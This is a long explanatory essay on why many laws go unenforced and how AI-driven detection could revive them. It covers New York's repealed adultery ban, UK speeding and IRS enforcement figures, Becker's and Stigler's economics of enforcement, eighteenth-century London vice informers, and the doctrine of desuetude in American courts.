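# Unused laws and the limits of enforcement: how technology could make dormant statutes easier to apply

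## What it means for a law to go unenforced

An unenforced law remains valid, but officials seldom or never penalise people who break it. New York's ban on adultery was such a law for most of its history. The state made adultery a crime in 1907 and repealed the ban on 22 November 2024, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the repeal and, as Fortune (2024) reported, called the ban a "silly, outdated statute". Until then, a married person who had sex with someone other than their spouse committed a misdemeanor, as did the other person, and each risked up to three months in jail.

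Hardly anyone was charged under New York's adultery law. Charles Lavine, the assemblyman who sponsored its repeal, counted 13 people charged and five convicted, though Michigan Public's *Adultery is no longer illegal in New York* (2024) notes that some court records are hard to access. The state's criminal justice agency found ten people since 1979 for whom adultery was the most serious charge, according to Gothamist's *It's illegal to cheat on your spouse in NY* (2024). Neither count is exact, but the number of adulterers in a state of nearly twenty million people must have been much higher than either.

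New York's adultery ban survived because politicians thought repealing it was riskier than leaving it alone. In the 1960s, a state commission rewriting the penal code found the ban practically impossible to enforce and proposed dropping it. The Assembly at first agreed, but restored the ban after one politician argued that repeal might look like an endorsement of infidelity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheating on your spouse is a crime in New York* (2024). Adultery remained a crime in the penal code, but the courts almost never treated it as one. This gap takes its usual name from the title of a 1910 article by the legal scholar Roscoe Pound, "Law in Books and Law in Action". The last known exception came in 2010, when police in the small city of Batavia caught a woman in a sex act with a man in a park. Prosecutors charged her with adultery and public lewdness, then dropped the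 adultery charge when she pleaded guilty to lewdness. The man was charged only with lewdness, although the adultery statute covered both partners.

### From violation to penalty

To enforce a law, officials must detect a violation, identify the person responsible, find the law that applies, bring a charge, decide the case and collect the penalty. These six steps make up the enforcement chain, and a failure at any one of them usually ends the matter. Speeding in England and Wales is a convenient example because the government publishes figures for most of the chain.

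Enforcement starts with detection, and most speeding is never detected. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) found that 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, and 44% did on motorways. Those figures come from sites with free-flowing traffic and no junctions, sharp bends or speed cameras, so the rate across the whole network is lower, but speeding is still common. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026) counted 2,536,194 speeding offences in 2024 outside London's Metropolitan Police, 98% of them caught by camera. All the motoring offences in the same count, including speeding, came to about one for every 100,000 vehicle miles travelled.

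The police must then establish who was driving, because the camera records the vehicle but the penalty falls on the driver. If they cannot, they cancel the case. They cancelled 490,272 motoring cases in 2024, 60% more than in 2019, though that total also includes cases involving emergency vehicles and cases that missed the six-month deadline for reaching court.

Finding the applicable law takes almost no effort in a speeding case, because an officer only has to compare the driver's speed with the limit on a roadside sign. It takes much more effort when the conduct is unusual and no living prosecutor has used the relevant statute.

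At the charging step, the police can choose how to deal with a speeding driver. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) advises forces that exceeding the limit by a fairly small amount might justify a court summons near a school at certain hours, while a similar offence in the middle of the night might merit a fixed penalty or just words of advice. In the Home Office count, 54% of speeding cases ended in a retraining course, which a driver can take only once in three years for the same offence. Most other drivers accepted a fixed penalty, a set fine offered in place of prosecution.

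A judge decides only a minority of cases. Courts in England and Wales found 205,522 people guilty of speed limit offences in 2024. The last step, collection, works well. Drivers had paid 97% of the fixed penalties that put points on a licence by the time the Home Office gathered its data. The court stage before it is weaker. Some forces told the Home Office that they had stepped up enforcement while court capacity stayed limited, and that some low-priority offences could not reach court within the six-month limit. Cameras had made offences cheap to detect, but no similar change had made it cheaper to take them through court.

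### Four kinds of rarely enforced law

A short list of prosecutions can have quite different causes, and the cause determines what would have to change before the list grew longer.

Some laws are lightly enforced because violations are hard to detect. The police want to catch drunk drivers, for example, but a speed camera cannot measure alcohol, so an officer has to stop the car and ask for a breath sample. The 26 police forces with comparable data carried out 167,095 roadside tests in 2024, of which 24,823 (15%) were positive or refused. Testing ranged from 2 per 1,000 residents in the West Midlands to 11 per 1,000 in Cumbria, so some of the apparent difference in drink-driving between two such places will reflect how often officers tested. A better detector would increase the number of penalties even if attitudes to the law stayed the same.

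Other laws go unenforced because officials choose to ignore them. Around 1930 the political scientist Schuyler Wallace asked American district attorneys whether they ever used their discretion to nullify outdated or unpopular laws. *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement* (2025), a law review article that revisits the survey, reports that nearly all of the roughly 300 who replied admitted there were many laws they never enforced. They most often mentioned Sunday closing laws, bans on adultery and fornication, and parts of the traffic code. Violations were often easy to detect, since anyone could see which shops opened on a Sunday. The article calls the practice "categorical nonenforcement", meaning a policy or habit that predictably spares a whole class of cases, rather than a decision on the facts of one case. The article also finds that prosecutors in some times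 and places left serious crimes such as lynching, rape and domestic violence unpunished, and some of Wallace's respondents said civil rights laws were among those that could be neglected.

A **dormant law** is a statute that is still valid but has gone unenforced, or almost unenforced, for a long time. The standard American example is the Logan Act of 1799, which makes it a crime for citizens to conduct unauthorised diplomacy with a foreign government to influence that government or defeat the measures of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018), a briefing for members of Congress, found two indictments in its history and no convictions. The first, in 1803, was against a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article in favour of a separate western nation allied to France, and the second, in 1853, was against a man who had written a letter to the president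 of Mexico. In 1964 a federal court doubted that the Act was constitutional but did not decide the question. Politicians still call for its use, usually against their opponents. Senator Bob Dole argued in 1980 that "it is on the books, and it should be enforced". An official who wants to apply a dormant law needs no new legislation. In 2025, for example, the US government began to apply a 1940 law on the registration of non-citizens.

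A **blocked law** is a statute that stays on the books but that officials cannot enforce because of a court ruling. Texas has one in section 21.06 of its penal code, which makes "homosexual conduct" an offence. The US Supreme Court ruled such laws unconstitutional in 2003, which stopped their enforcement, but only a legislature can repeal a statute. *Texas HB653* (2026), a bill filed in the Texas Legislature on 9 November 2026, would remove the section, along with passages in the state's health code that still require sex-education materials to describe homosexual conduct as a crime. A blocked law can become enforceable again if the ruling is overturned. When the Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, nearly half the states still had old abortion bans on their books, and some of these became usable within hours, according to Brooke Karsteter in the *University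 of Cincinnati Law Review*. In the same case, Justice Clarence Thomas urged the Court to reconsider its 2003 decision.

People often call blocked laws "zombie laws", which causes some confusion. Karsteter applies the label both to statutes that courts have ruled unconstitutional and to ones that officials merely neglect, such as South Carolina's ban on minors playing pinball. Only the indifference of officials prevents prosecutions under the pinball ban, while the Texas statute is blocked by a precedent that binds every lower court. A defiant official can still cause trouble despite such a precedent. After the Supreme Court ruled against state bans on same-sex marriage, Roy Moore, then Alabama's chief justice, directed state officials to keep enforcing Alabama's ban.

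A single statute can fit several of these descriptions. Violations of New York's adultery law were hard to detect, prosecutors ignored it, and by the end it was dormant. It might also have become a blocked law, since the 2003 ruling cast doubt on adultery bans, but no court had occasion to settle the question in New York.

### Discretion, selection and full enforcement

Enforcement discretion is the freedom of officials to decide which violations to pursue and which to ignore. American prosecutors have a great deal of it. They can generally bring a charge whenever they have probable cause, a fairly undemanding standard of evidence, and they can decline to bring one even when the proof is strong. Police officers exercise discretion earlier, and fewer people see them do it. Joseph Goldstein observed in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process* that legislatures write criminal laws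 as if they were commands to the police, but officers' decisions not to act largely set the outer limit of enforcement. Some discretion seems unavoidable. In a 2023 immigration case, reported in The Columbian's *Supreme Court allows a Biden policy to take effect*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the government never has enough resources to pursue everyone who breaks a law, so it has to set priorities.

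Selective enforcement means applying a law to some violators and not to others. Nearly all enforcement is selective by this definition, though the phrase sounds like an accusation. British police select by season, carrying out more breath tests in December than in any other month, and nobody thinks this improper. Selection becomes unlawful only when it rests on forbidden grounds, such as race. Outsiders may be unable to tell why someone was selected. In the Batavia case, prosecutors charged one of two people under a statute that covered both, and the reason is not clear from the record of the charges alone.

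Full enforcement is the opposite extreme, in which officials detect and penalise every violation, or nearly every one. Herman Goldstein discussed it in *Police Discretion*, a paper he gave in 1963 while working for the head of the Chicago police. He described it as a duty on the police to enforce all statutes and ordinances "at all times against all offenders", without giving warnings or ignoring violations. He illustrated the difficulty with a story about a friend, a city manager, whose council included a man obsessed with expired parking meters. The manager told him that the city could assign one officer to all its meters or, if the council voted the money, one officer to each meter, which would make a summons reasonably certain as soon as the time ran out.

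### Why the question has become urgent

Enforcement is expensive when it depends on officers. Artificial intelligence lowers that cost because it can do work that once needed many officials, even though the statutes stay the same. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that limited human administrative capacity has always meant that only some violations are enforced against. AI systems already carry out legal research and interpret contracts, and Kolt expects that they could also look for tax evasion, watch street cameras for traffic offences and issue the citations. With enough speed and scale, they could for the first time make possible what Kolt calls "perfect enforcement", in which even the most minor infraction is detected and penalised. Legislatures wrote most existing statutes without expecting this to be possible.

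One fear is that easier enforcement would make the law too severe. A person can live comfortably under a thousand petty rules if nobody checks, a point the AI policy writer Dean Ball has raised in arguing about imperfect enforcement. A more serious fear is that officials would choose whom to punish. Kolt warns that AI-enabled enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the systems. Modern penal codes cover so much conduct that prosecutors already have a large pool of possible targets. A government that wanted to punish a particular group could use software to check its members' records against the entire code, including dormant statutes, and produce a valid charge against a great many of them. Each case might look lawful on its own, even though the government had abused its power in choosing whom to search.

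The main objection is that a shortage of labour may not be what has kept these laws idle. New York prosecutors left adultery alone because they and most of the public had stopped regarding it as their business, not because they lacked staff, and software does not change that. Easier detection also does not provide more judges, as British police forces found when their speeding cases ran out of time. But those forces were dealing with millions of drivers. A government targeting a few hundred critics would already have the will to prosecute and would need far less court time.

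## How limited capacity decides which laws are enforced

The British courts that run out of time for speeding cases are an example of an **enforcement bottleneck**, the step in enforcement with the least capacity. The bottleneck limits how many violations officials can punish, so adding capacity at other steps makes little difference.

In a hypothetical city, drivers break a parking rule a million times a year. Wardens detect 1,000 of those violations, and every case goes to court. The city then installs cameras that detect 100,000 violations a year, but it adds no staff or courtrooms.

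| Step | Cases a year with wardens | Cases a year with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the violation | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Identifying the driver (capacity) | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Charging (capacity) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Deciding the case (capacity) | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Collecting the fine (capacity) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| **Fines actually imposed** | **1,000** | **1,200** |

Before the cameras arrived, every driver the wardens caught paid a fine, so detection limited the number of fines. The court's capacity is now the limit, and fines have risen by only a fifth even though detection has risen a hundredfold. The chance that a violation leads to a fine has therefore gone from 0.1% to 0.12%.

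The court could handle more cases if the city offered drivers a fixed penalty. If nine in ten accepted it and skipped the hearing, 1,200 hearings would be enough for 12,000 fines. But the city's prosecutors can bring only 5,000 charges, so they would become the bottleneck. Multiplying the current number of penalties by the improvement in detection will therefore usually give much too high a forecast of a new detector's effect, unless the later steps can also handle more cases.

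The cameras also let officials decide which drivers are fined. That used to depend, more or less by chance, on where wardens made their rounds. The number of fines has hardly changed, but officials now have 100,000 recorded violations to choose from and can take 1,200 of them to court. They might choose at random, start with the worst offenders, or look up the names of people they dislike.

### The expected penalty

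The bottleneck limits how many people pay. What a rule costs the people who break it also depends on the size of the penalty. The economist Gary Becker (1968) combined the two in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that applied the ordinary economics of choice to crime. In its simplest form, the expected penalty is

E = p × f

where p is the probability that a violation ends in conviction and f is the punishment, expressed in money. A one in ten chance of a $1,000 fine gives an expected penalty of $100, and so does a certain fine of $100.

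Those two threats need not deter equally. Becker assumed that people weigh the satisfaction they would get from each outcome, so their attitude to risk matters. A person who dislikes risk will be deterred more by the small chance of a large fine, while a person who enjoys risk will respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment. Judges commonly believed that certainty of punishment deterred more than severity, and early estimates Becker cited for seven serious crimes mostly supported this. If this is right, better detection should reduce offending more than an equal percentage increase in fines would.

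Suppose a council sets a fine of $500 when its wardens catch one violation in 1,000. The expected penalty per violation is 50 cents. The council later installs cameras that catch half of all violations, keeps the fine at $500 and has enough staff to process every case. The expected penalty rises to $250, 500 times what it was, although nobody has voted to make the law harsher.

The effect is clearest for someone who breaks the rule often. Under the old system, a driver who does so 100 times a year has about a 10% chance of receiving a fine, and pays $50 a year on average. Under the new system, the same driver would receive about 50 fines, totalling $25,000. Few drivers would continue long enough to owe that much, and a council that wanted obedience might be pleased. But the first few fines could arrive before the driver knew about the change. To keep the expected penalty at 50 cents per violation,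 the council would have to cut the fine to $1.

Becker's theory predicts that better police technology lowers the punishment that serves society best, and Becker suggested that this might explain why punishments had grown milder as policing improved. But that trend took generations, and a council that installs cameras is under no comparable pressure to revise its fines within a few months.

Frequent detection spreads punishment more evenly. In the wardens' system, 999 violations out of 1,000 cost the driver nothing and one costs $500. Becker treated this inequality as a possible social harm in its own right. He measured it by dividing the spread of penalties by their average, which gives √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of being caught. The result is about 32 when officials catch one violation in 1,000, and 1 when they catch half. Cameras with a $1 fine would be as lenient on average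 as wardens with a $500 fine, and much fairer.

### Why governments stop short of full enforcement

A government could push p close to 1 for most offences if it spent enough. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970), the economist George Stigler gave one "decisive reason" why it should not: enforcement is costly. He wrote that with enough policemen, the authorities could identify almost every speeding car. A sensible government stops hiring them once spending another dollar to reduce harm from offences would do no more good than spending it elsewhere.

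Becker had written the same trade-off as a sum that the government should make as small as possible:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here L is the total loss to society and O is the number of offences. D(O) is the harm the offences do to other people minus the gain to the offenders. C(p, O) is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with the probability of conviction. The last term is the cost of the punishments. The factor b is roughly zero for a fine, because a fine only moves money from one person to others, and greater than one for prison, because taxpayers pay for it on top of what the prisoner loses.

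Under this formula, if offenders care only about the expected penalty, a government can halve p, double f and get the same deterrence with fewer police. Repeating this leads to almost no police and enormous fines. Becker thought that political pressure to economise in this way might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught so few offenders but punished them so severely.

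The strategy has practical limits. Juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Stigler added that severe penalties for small offences remove the reason to avoid large ones, since a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. He also counted the conviction of innocent people among the harms of enforcement, because an agency could catch most of the guilty if it didn't matter how many innocent people it convicted too.

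Agencies seldom calculate how much enforcement they should do. Stigler complained that the Federal Trade Commission reported inspecting 12,625 plants in a year to check fur and textile labels, and settling 213 cases, but had no standard for deciding whether that was too much or too little.

Stigler's argument depends on the price of detection, which cameras have since cut for speeding. By the same reasoning, a government should enforce more when enforcement becomes cheaper, but not necessarily against every offence. Becker worked out the extreme case in which catching and convicting people costs nothing and the only punishment is a fine. Even then, the best policy is to set the fine equal to the harm that one more offence would do and let people decide whether to pay it. A driver rushing to a hospital might reasonably speed and accept the fine. When enforcement is free, a government should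 eliminate an offence completely only if every instance does more harm than good.

Stigler objected to counting the offender's gain at all, and asked what evidence showed that society valued the satisfaction a murderer gets from murder. His objection is persuasive for murder but less so for a minor offense such as letting a parking meter expire. The disagreement matters less for a dormant law such as New York's old adultery ban, because most people had stopped thinking the state should punish adultery. If they were right, neither economist's argument gives a reason to enforce the ban, even if enforcement costs very little.

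### How large the gap is

In criminal law, tax and charity supervision, there are many more possible violations than officials examine. The statistics cover different stages of enforcement, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

American police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Police usually clear a crime by arresting someone, but they can also clear it by "exceptional means", for example when the offender they identified has died. Not every arrest leads to a conviction, and many victims of theft never call the police, so the share of property crimes that end in a penalty must be well below 17%.

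Violent crimes are solved more often than property crimes partly because the offenders are easier to identify. As Becker noted, the victim of an armed robbery has often seen the robber, while the owner of a stolen car usually has not seen the thief. The state also pursues serious crimes more persistently.

Workload may help explain changes in the share of murders that police solve. The crime analyst Jeff Asher reported in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* that police cleared around 60% of murders before the COVID-19 pandemic and around 50% in 2021 and 2022, after which the rate steadily recovered. The murder rate moved the other way, reaching 6.6 per 100,000 people in 2020 and again in 2022 before falling to 4.1 in 2025, according to the FBI. Detectives with fewer new cases can spend longer on each, though the national figures don't isolate this effect.

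The gap is much wider in tax. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited 0.36% of the individual returns filed for the tax years 2015 to 2023, and 7.9% of those with reported income of $10 million or more, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. The agency explains that over the past decade it has received more returns, and more complicated ones, with fewer resources to examine them.

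Recent staff cuts at the IRS are close to a natural experiment in how capacity affects enforcement. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury inspector general that oversees the agency, found that the IRS had about 103,000 employees in January 2025 and about 77,000 in May. Audit and collection staff fell from 27,217 to 19,612 over the fiscal year, and the number of individual audits the agency started fell by 30%, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), an account of the inspector general's later report. The division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March to September because of "uncertainty around the availability of resources", as quoted in The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). Small business owners had the same duty to declare income during the pause, but were much less likely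 to face a new audit.

The IRS paused several kinds of automated collection notices during and after the pandemic and restarted them in February 2024. According to Taxgirl, collecting debts the agency already knew about produced $81.8 billion of its $93.8 billion in enforcement revenue in 2025. But the IRS attributes only $94 billion of its projected $696 billion tax shortfall for 2022 to people who didn't pay the tax they had reported. It attributes $539 billion to people who reported too little, and finding hidden income often takes an auditor.

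A shortage of auditors also affects who gets audited. In 2025, 81% of the audits the IRS closed were conducted by post. These produced $7.7 billion in recommended extra tax, while the 19% conducted in the field produced $19.1 billion. For tax year 2022, people claiming the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers, filed 15% of individual returns but accounted for 38% of those audited. Postal audits are cheap, which probably explains much of that imbalance. An agency with too few skilled staff will do more of the work they can finish quickly, even if other work would bring in more money.

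Charities and other tax-exempt organisations face few checks either. The IRS recognised nearly 2.1 million of them in 2025. That year it examined 7,914 returns from such organisations, retirement plans and government bodies combined, or fewer than four for every 1,000 exempt organisations. It also carried out fewer of its lighter reviews and revoked fewer exemptions for breaking the rules. TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) attributes most of these declines to workforce changes and how the agency allocated its resources.

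### Who fills the gap

When the enforcement system cannot handle every case, police officers often decide which ones not to pursue. In a 1960 article, Joseph Goldstein called these decisions "low-visibility" because an officer who walks away may leave no record for anyone to review.

Goldstein described three such practices. Police ignored drug offences by informers who could lead them to bigger dealers. They dropped serious assaults when the victim did not want to prosecute. They harassed people who ran illegal gambling with searches and arrests they did not expect to end in convictions. Each practice saved effort or put it to another use, but also required officers to judge who deserved the law's protection or penalties. Goldstein did not think officers should make such judgements unseen, and proposed a board to review police policies on non-enforcement.

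Legislators keep adding new laws. The legal scholar William Stuntz explained why in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001). A legislator who votes to create a new crime gets credit for condemning something voters dislike. The vote has little downside, because the legislature does not have to fund the prosecution of everyone who commits the crime. Voters also have little reason to object to a broad definition, as long as they trust prosecutors to leave ordinary people alone.

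Prosecutors also gain from having more crimes on the books. When several offences overlap, they can charge the easiest to prove or threaten to charge them all. This gives defendants a stronger reason to plead guilty, which avoids a trial. A broad criminal code therefore eases the court bottleneck without new judges. Stuntz argued that judges had too little power over the content of criminal law to stop this, so the code kept growing and prosecutors increasingly decided what it meant in practice. Federal criminal law is now so large that there is no agreed count of its offences.

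Stuntz wrote about the United States, where most local prosecutors are elected and most convictions come from guilty pleas. The argument is weaker for countries without those features. Even in the United States, legislatures sometimes repeal crimes, as New York did with adultery. But if Stuntz is broadly right, many criminal statutes are broad because legislators assumed that officials would apply them sparingly. If enforcement became easy, that assumption would no longer hold, even if the statutes stayed the same.

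### Volunteer informers in London

Governments and private groups increased enforcement capacity long before they had computers. In the early 1690s, Protestant campaigners in London formed the Societies for the Reformation of Manners to revive neglected laws against swearing, drunkenness, Sunday trading and prostitution. The constables responsible for enforcing these laws were mostly unpaid householders serving a short term, and they were reluctant to prosecute their neighbours. Queen Mary supported the campaign early on with a 1691 letter urging the magistrates of Middlesex to apply the laws.

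The societies added capacity at almost every step of enforcement. Volunteer informers noted who had sworn or opened a shop on a Sunday. The societies gave them summaries of the statutes, so they knew what counted as an offence, and printed blank warrants so that a magistrate had only to fill in the details. For swearing, drunkenness and Sunday trading, a single magistrate could convict on sworn evidence without a jury. A constable then collected the fine, which for these offences generally went to the poor of the parish. The societies insisted that their informers took no share.

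The societies reported bringing 3,299 prosecutions in and around London in 1708, including 1,255 for lewd and disorderly behaviour, 1,187 for Sunday trading and 626 for swearing. In their account for 1738, they reported a total of 101,683 since the campaign began, or more than 2,000 a year in a city of over half a million people. The societies had an incentive to report large numbers, but even a much lower total would be a remarkable revival of laws that officials had largely ignored.

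The campaign depended on people outside the societies, and many of them came to dislike it. Some magistrates distrusted the informers and objected to convicting people without giving them a chance to answer the charge. Daniel Defoe complained in 1698 that the laws caught the poor while rich men, including magistrates, committed the same vices freely. Jonathan Swift wrote in 1709 that the societies had reportedly become a trade that enriched dishonest informers, despite the societies' rule against taking a share of the fines.

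Hostility could turn into violence. In 1709 three soldiers killed John Dent, a constable who worked with the societies, while he was helping to arrest a woman in Covent Garden. Most of the judges who considered the case held that the arrest was unlawful and that the killing was manslaughter rather than murder. The ruling showed other constables that the law might not fully protect them if they arrested women merely on suspicion of prostitution.

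The societies could now find offenders, but they were limited mainly by their need for magistrates willing to convict, constables willing to make arrests and volunteers willing to inform on people who might recognise them in the street. Public anger wore down all three groups, and the campaign gradually lost its powerful supporters. By the late 1730s the societies were bringing only a few hundred prosecutions a year, mostly for Sunday trading, and they stopped work soon afterwards. Parliament had not repealed the vice laws, so another group with enough people could still use them.

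## What courts do about disused and selectively enforced laws

The vice laws that the London societies left behind stayed in force because English courts do not accept **desuetude**, the doctrine that a statute loses its force through long disuse. Courts elsewhere have accepted it, and a defendant who can rely on it has a complete defence to a charge under a dormant law. Like England, nearly all of the United States has no such defence.

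### Custom and command

Desuetude goes back at least to Roman law. The jurist Julian reasoned that statutes bind people only because the people have accepted them, and that people can express their will through their conduct as well as their votes. If so, everyone's silent agreement can repeal a statute. Roman lawyers also required the public to have disregarded the law so widely, and for so long, that ignoring it had become a custom. Disuse alone was not enough, as Johnson (2022) explains in *Dealing with Dead Crimes*, since a law might go unenforced because hardly anyone broke it or because the emperor had shown mercy to a few offenders.

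Scots lawyers took a similar view of acts of the old Scottish Parliament, which ended when Scotland joined England in 1707. They too looked for open and widespread violation as well as a lack of prosecutions. Scholars disagree about how common the doctrine is in the rest of Europe. Suber, in *Amendment by Desuetude*, calls it common in countries whose law descends from Roman law, but Johnson reports that French, Spanish, Dutch and Italian lawyers rejected it and that it revived mainly in nineteenth-century Germany.

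English lawyers once seemed open to the idea that a law could lapse through disuse. A table of statutes printed in 1608 marked some of them "OB", for obsolete, and in 1795 a court declined to apply a statute that nobody had enforced for ninety years. But William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century writer on English law, insisted that no custom could override an act of Parliament, and modern English judges agree with him. The two positions reflect different views of what makes something a law. Julian thought it was public acceptance, which the public can withdraw. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Austin, who strongly influenced English lawyers, held that every law is a command, and that a command remains one even when people disobey it.

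Before the Civil War, a few American courts accepted that a law could lapse through disuse, a doctrine called desuetude. In 1840 the Iowa Supreme Court considered whether a debt was valid if it arose from settlement on public land, which a federal statute had made a crime some thirty years earlier. Settlers had ignored the ban from the start, and the court refused to revive it without notice because doing so could have put many of them in prison. Courts in South Carolina and Pennsylvania issued similar rulings in the 1850s, though all three cases were civil disputes. The Iowa and Pennsylvania courts had both abandoned this doctrine by the late 1880s. In 1884 Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the punishment of Philadelphia fireworks sellers under a 163-year-old statute that a digest of the state's laws had described as obsolete.

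### Reviving a law against segregation

In 1872 and 1873 the legislature of the District of Columbia passed two acts that made it a crime for restaurants to refuse to serve well-behaved customers because of their race. Offenders faced a $100 fine and the loss of their licence for a year. Officials then ignored both acts for about 75 years, and many of Washington's restaurants turned Black customers away. In 1950 a group led by Mary Church Terrell, a Black educator, asked for service at a Thompson's cafeteria. The staff refused, and the District prosecuted the company.

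One appeals judge thought the acts had lapsed through disuse. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953) that the 1873 act was still enforceable. Justice William Douglas wrote that officials cannot repeal a law by failing to enforce it, because repealing laws, like enacting them, is the legislature's job. He accepted that a prosecution under a law nobody remembered could be hard on innocent people, but thought this was a reason for officials to enforce it gently and did not affect its validity. Terrell and her companions ate at Thompson's within days of the ruling.

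The case shows a problem with letting dormant laws lapse. The officials who had neglected these acts had little interest in protecting Black customers. If disuse repealed statutes, those officials could have abolished the acts by ignoring them. Prosecutors elsewhere, like some in Wallace's survey, could have done the same to other civil rights laws.

### When disuse keeps a challenge out of court

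Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879. Around 1960, a woman using the name Pauline Poe, who had lost three babies shortly after birth, wanted medical advice on avoiding another pregnancy. So did "Jane Doe", whose last pregnancy had left her partly paralysed. Their doctor, Lee Buxton, believed contraception was the safest treatment for both, but risked prosecution as an accessory if he recommended it. The patients, Poe's husband and the doctor asked the courts to declare the ban unconstitutional before anyone was charged.

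In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss challenges to Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for four of the five, found only one prosecution in more than 75 years, a test case that the state dropped in 1940 after a court had upheld the ban. He also noted that drugstores sold contraceptives openly. Frankfurter inferred a "tacit agreement" not to prosecute and declined to rule on "harmless, empty shadows".

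Douglas dissented, writing that no lawyer would advise a client to rely on such an agreement. Every birth-control clinic in Connecticut had closed because of the 1940 case and remained closed. The state's lawyer had told the Court that several shop owners had faced charges in minor police courts for selling contraceptives. Frankfurter had missed these cases in his search for prosecutions, so the ban may have been less dormant than it looked.

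Douglas soon turned out to be right. Buxton opened a clinic later in 1961 with Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood League, and Connecticut convicted them both as accessories. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned their convictions in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), holding that the ban violated a right of privacy.

After *Thompson* and *Poe*, disuse did not protect a person from prosecution, but it could prevent that person from challenging the law in advance. Johnson argues that the two rulings are consistent, because *Thompson* was about whether a statute still existed and *Poe* was about when a court should hear a constitutional challenge. That reading is fair, but the rulings still meant that Buxton had to risk a conviction to get a decision on whether the law was constitutional.

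### The argument from fair warning

Alexander Bickel, a constitutional scholar at Yale, thought *Poe* pointed to a better way of handling dormant laws. If Connecticut ever prosecuted a doctor or a married couple, he argued, the courts should dismiss the charge because of the law's long disuse. They would leave open whether the state could ban contraceptives, and the legislature could pass the ban again if it still wanted it.

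American courts strike down a criminal statute as vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so indefinite that officials can apply it however they like. Bickel argued that dormant laws create the same two problems. People who have watched others openly break a law for decades reasonably conclude that they may do the same, so the first prosecution takes them by surprise. And because so many people have broken the law, an official who revives it can choose almost anyone to prosecute.

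The comparison is imperfect, because even a careful reader cannot work out what a vague statute forbids, whereas anyone who looked up Connecticut's ban could see what it covered. A government could also give people warning by announcing that it will start enforcing an old law in six months. (Notice can matter even without a doctrine of desuetude. In 2025, some judges dismissed charges under the revived alien registration law for lack of evidence that the defendants knew they had to register.) But an announcement would not stop officials from choosing whom to charge, and Bickel's argument about that discretion is harder to answer.

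Bickel also thought that disuse removes the pressure for repeal. An unenforced law hurts few people badly enough for them to organise against it, so legislators leave it alone, even if they would never pass it today. By dismissing a prosecution, a court would force them to decide whether they still want the law. Connecticut is an odd example, because its legislators knew about the contraceptive ban and chose to keep it. They had repeatedly rejected bills to repeal it and, since 1940, had twice re-enacted it in general revisions of the state's statutes. Bickel could reply that legislators can easily keep a ban when they don't have to answer for arrests under it.

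### West Virginia's three-part test

The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals turned the fair-warning argument into a rule in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992). The manager of an oil company had embezzled $395,515. Charles Printz Jr., a lawyer and the owner's son, negotiated for the money's return and told the manager to accept a strict repayment plan or face prosecution. The talks failed, the owner went to the police and the manager pleaded guilty. The state bar's ethics committee then recommended a public reprimand for Printz. His offer also appeared to violate a 1923 statute, with roots in the reign of Elizabeth I, that made it a crime to take money for not prosecuting an offence.

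The court held that a criminal statute may be void for desuetude if it meets three conditions. The first is that it forbids only acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them (*malum prohibitum*), not acts that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*). Justice Richard Neely gave the example of a ban on axe murder. Even if prosecutors had not used it for decades, everyone would still know that killing someone with an axe was wrong. But a parent might see nothing wrong in offering not to prosecute an embezzler who returned the children's education fund.

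Under the second condition, people must have violated the statute openly and pervasively for a long period. This protects laws that are unused because everyone obeys them. The third condition is a conspicuous policy of not enforcing the statute. Neely took it from Frankfurter's opinion in *Poe*, which described Connecticut's inaction as "more than prosecutorial paralysis". Because of this condition, the test would probably not void a law that goes unenforced only because prosecutors lack staff.

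The 1923 statute met the court's test for voiding a disused law, though the evidence was thin in places. The last reported prosecution under it dated from 1938, and the court found no successful prosecution for a similar offence anywhere in the country in the previous 20 years. The main evidence that people openly broke the law was a textbook that described such negotiations as a normal part of legal practice. The court voided the statute only as applied to victims seeking their own money. A victim who demanded an extra $20,000 for staying silent would still be guilty of extortion. The legislature could restore the statute in full by passing it again.

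The first condition depends heavily on who is judging. Many people think adultery is wrong in itself, so a court could use the *Printz* test to preserve adultery laws, the most familiar kind of dormant law. A judge in 1953 who thought turning away Black customers was wrong only because a statute prohibited it could have used the test to void the acts in *Thompson*.

Later West Virginia cases have stretched the doctrine. In *State Ex Rel. Canterbury v. Blake* (2003), the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals blocked the trial of a pawnshop operator because a 1981 statute had fallen into desuetude in Fayette County. The ruling meant that one county's officials could make a state law unenforceable there by not enforcing it. In July 2022 a trial judge used desuetude as one ground for blocking the state's abortion ban, which was more than 150 years old. That was a doubtful use of the *Printz*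 test, because officials had been legally barred from enforcing the ban for half a century. The legislature passed a new ban that September, which is how Bickel thought the process should work.

### Should judges decide when a law has died?

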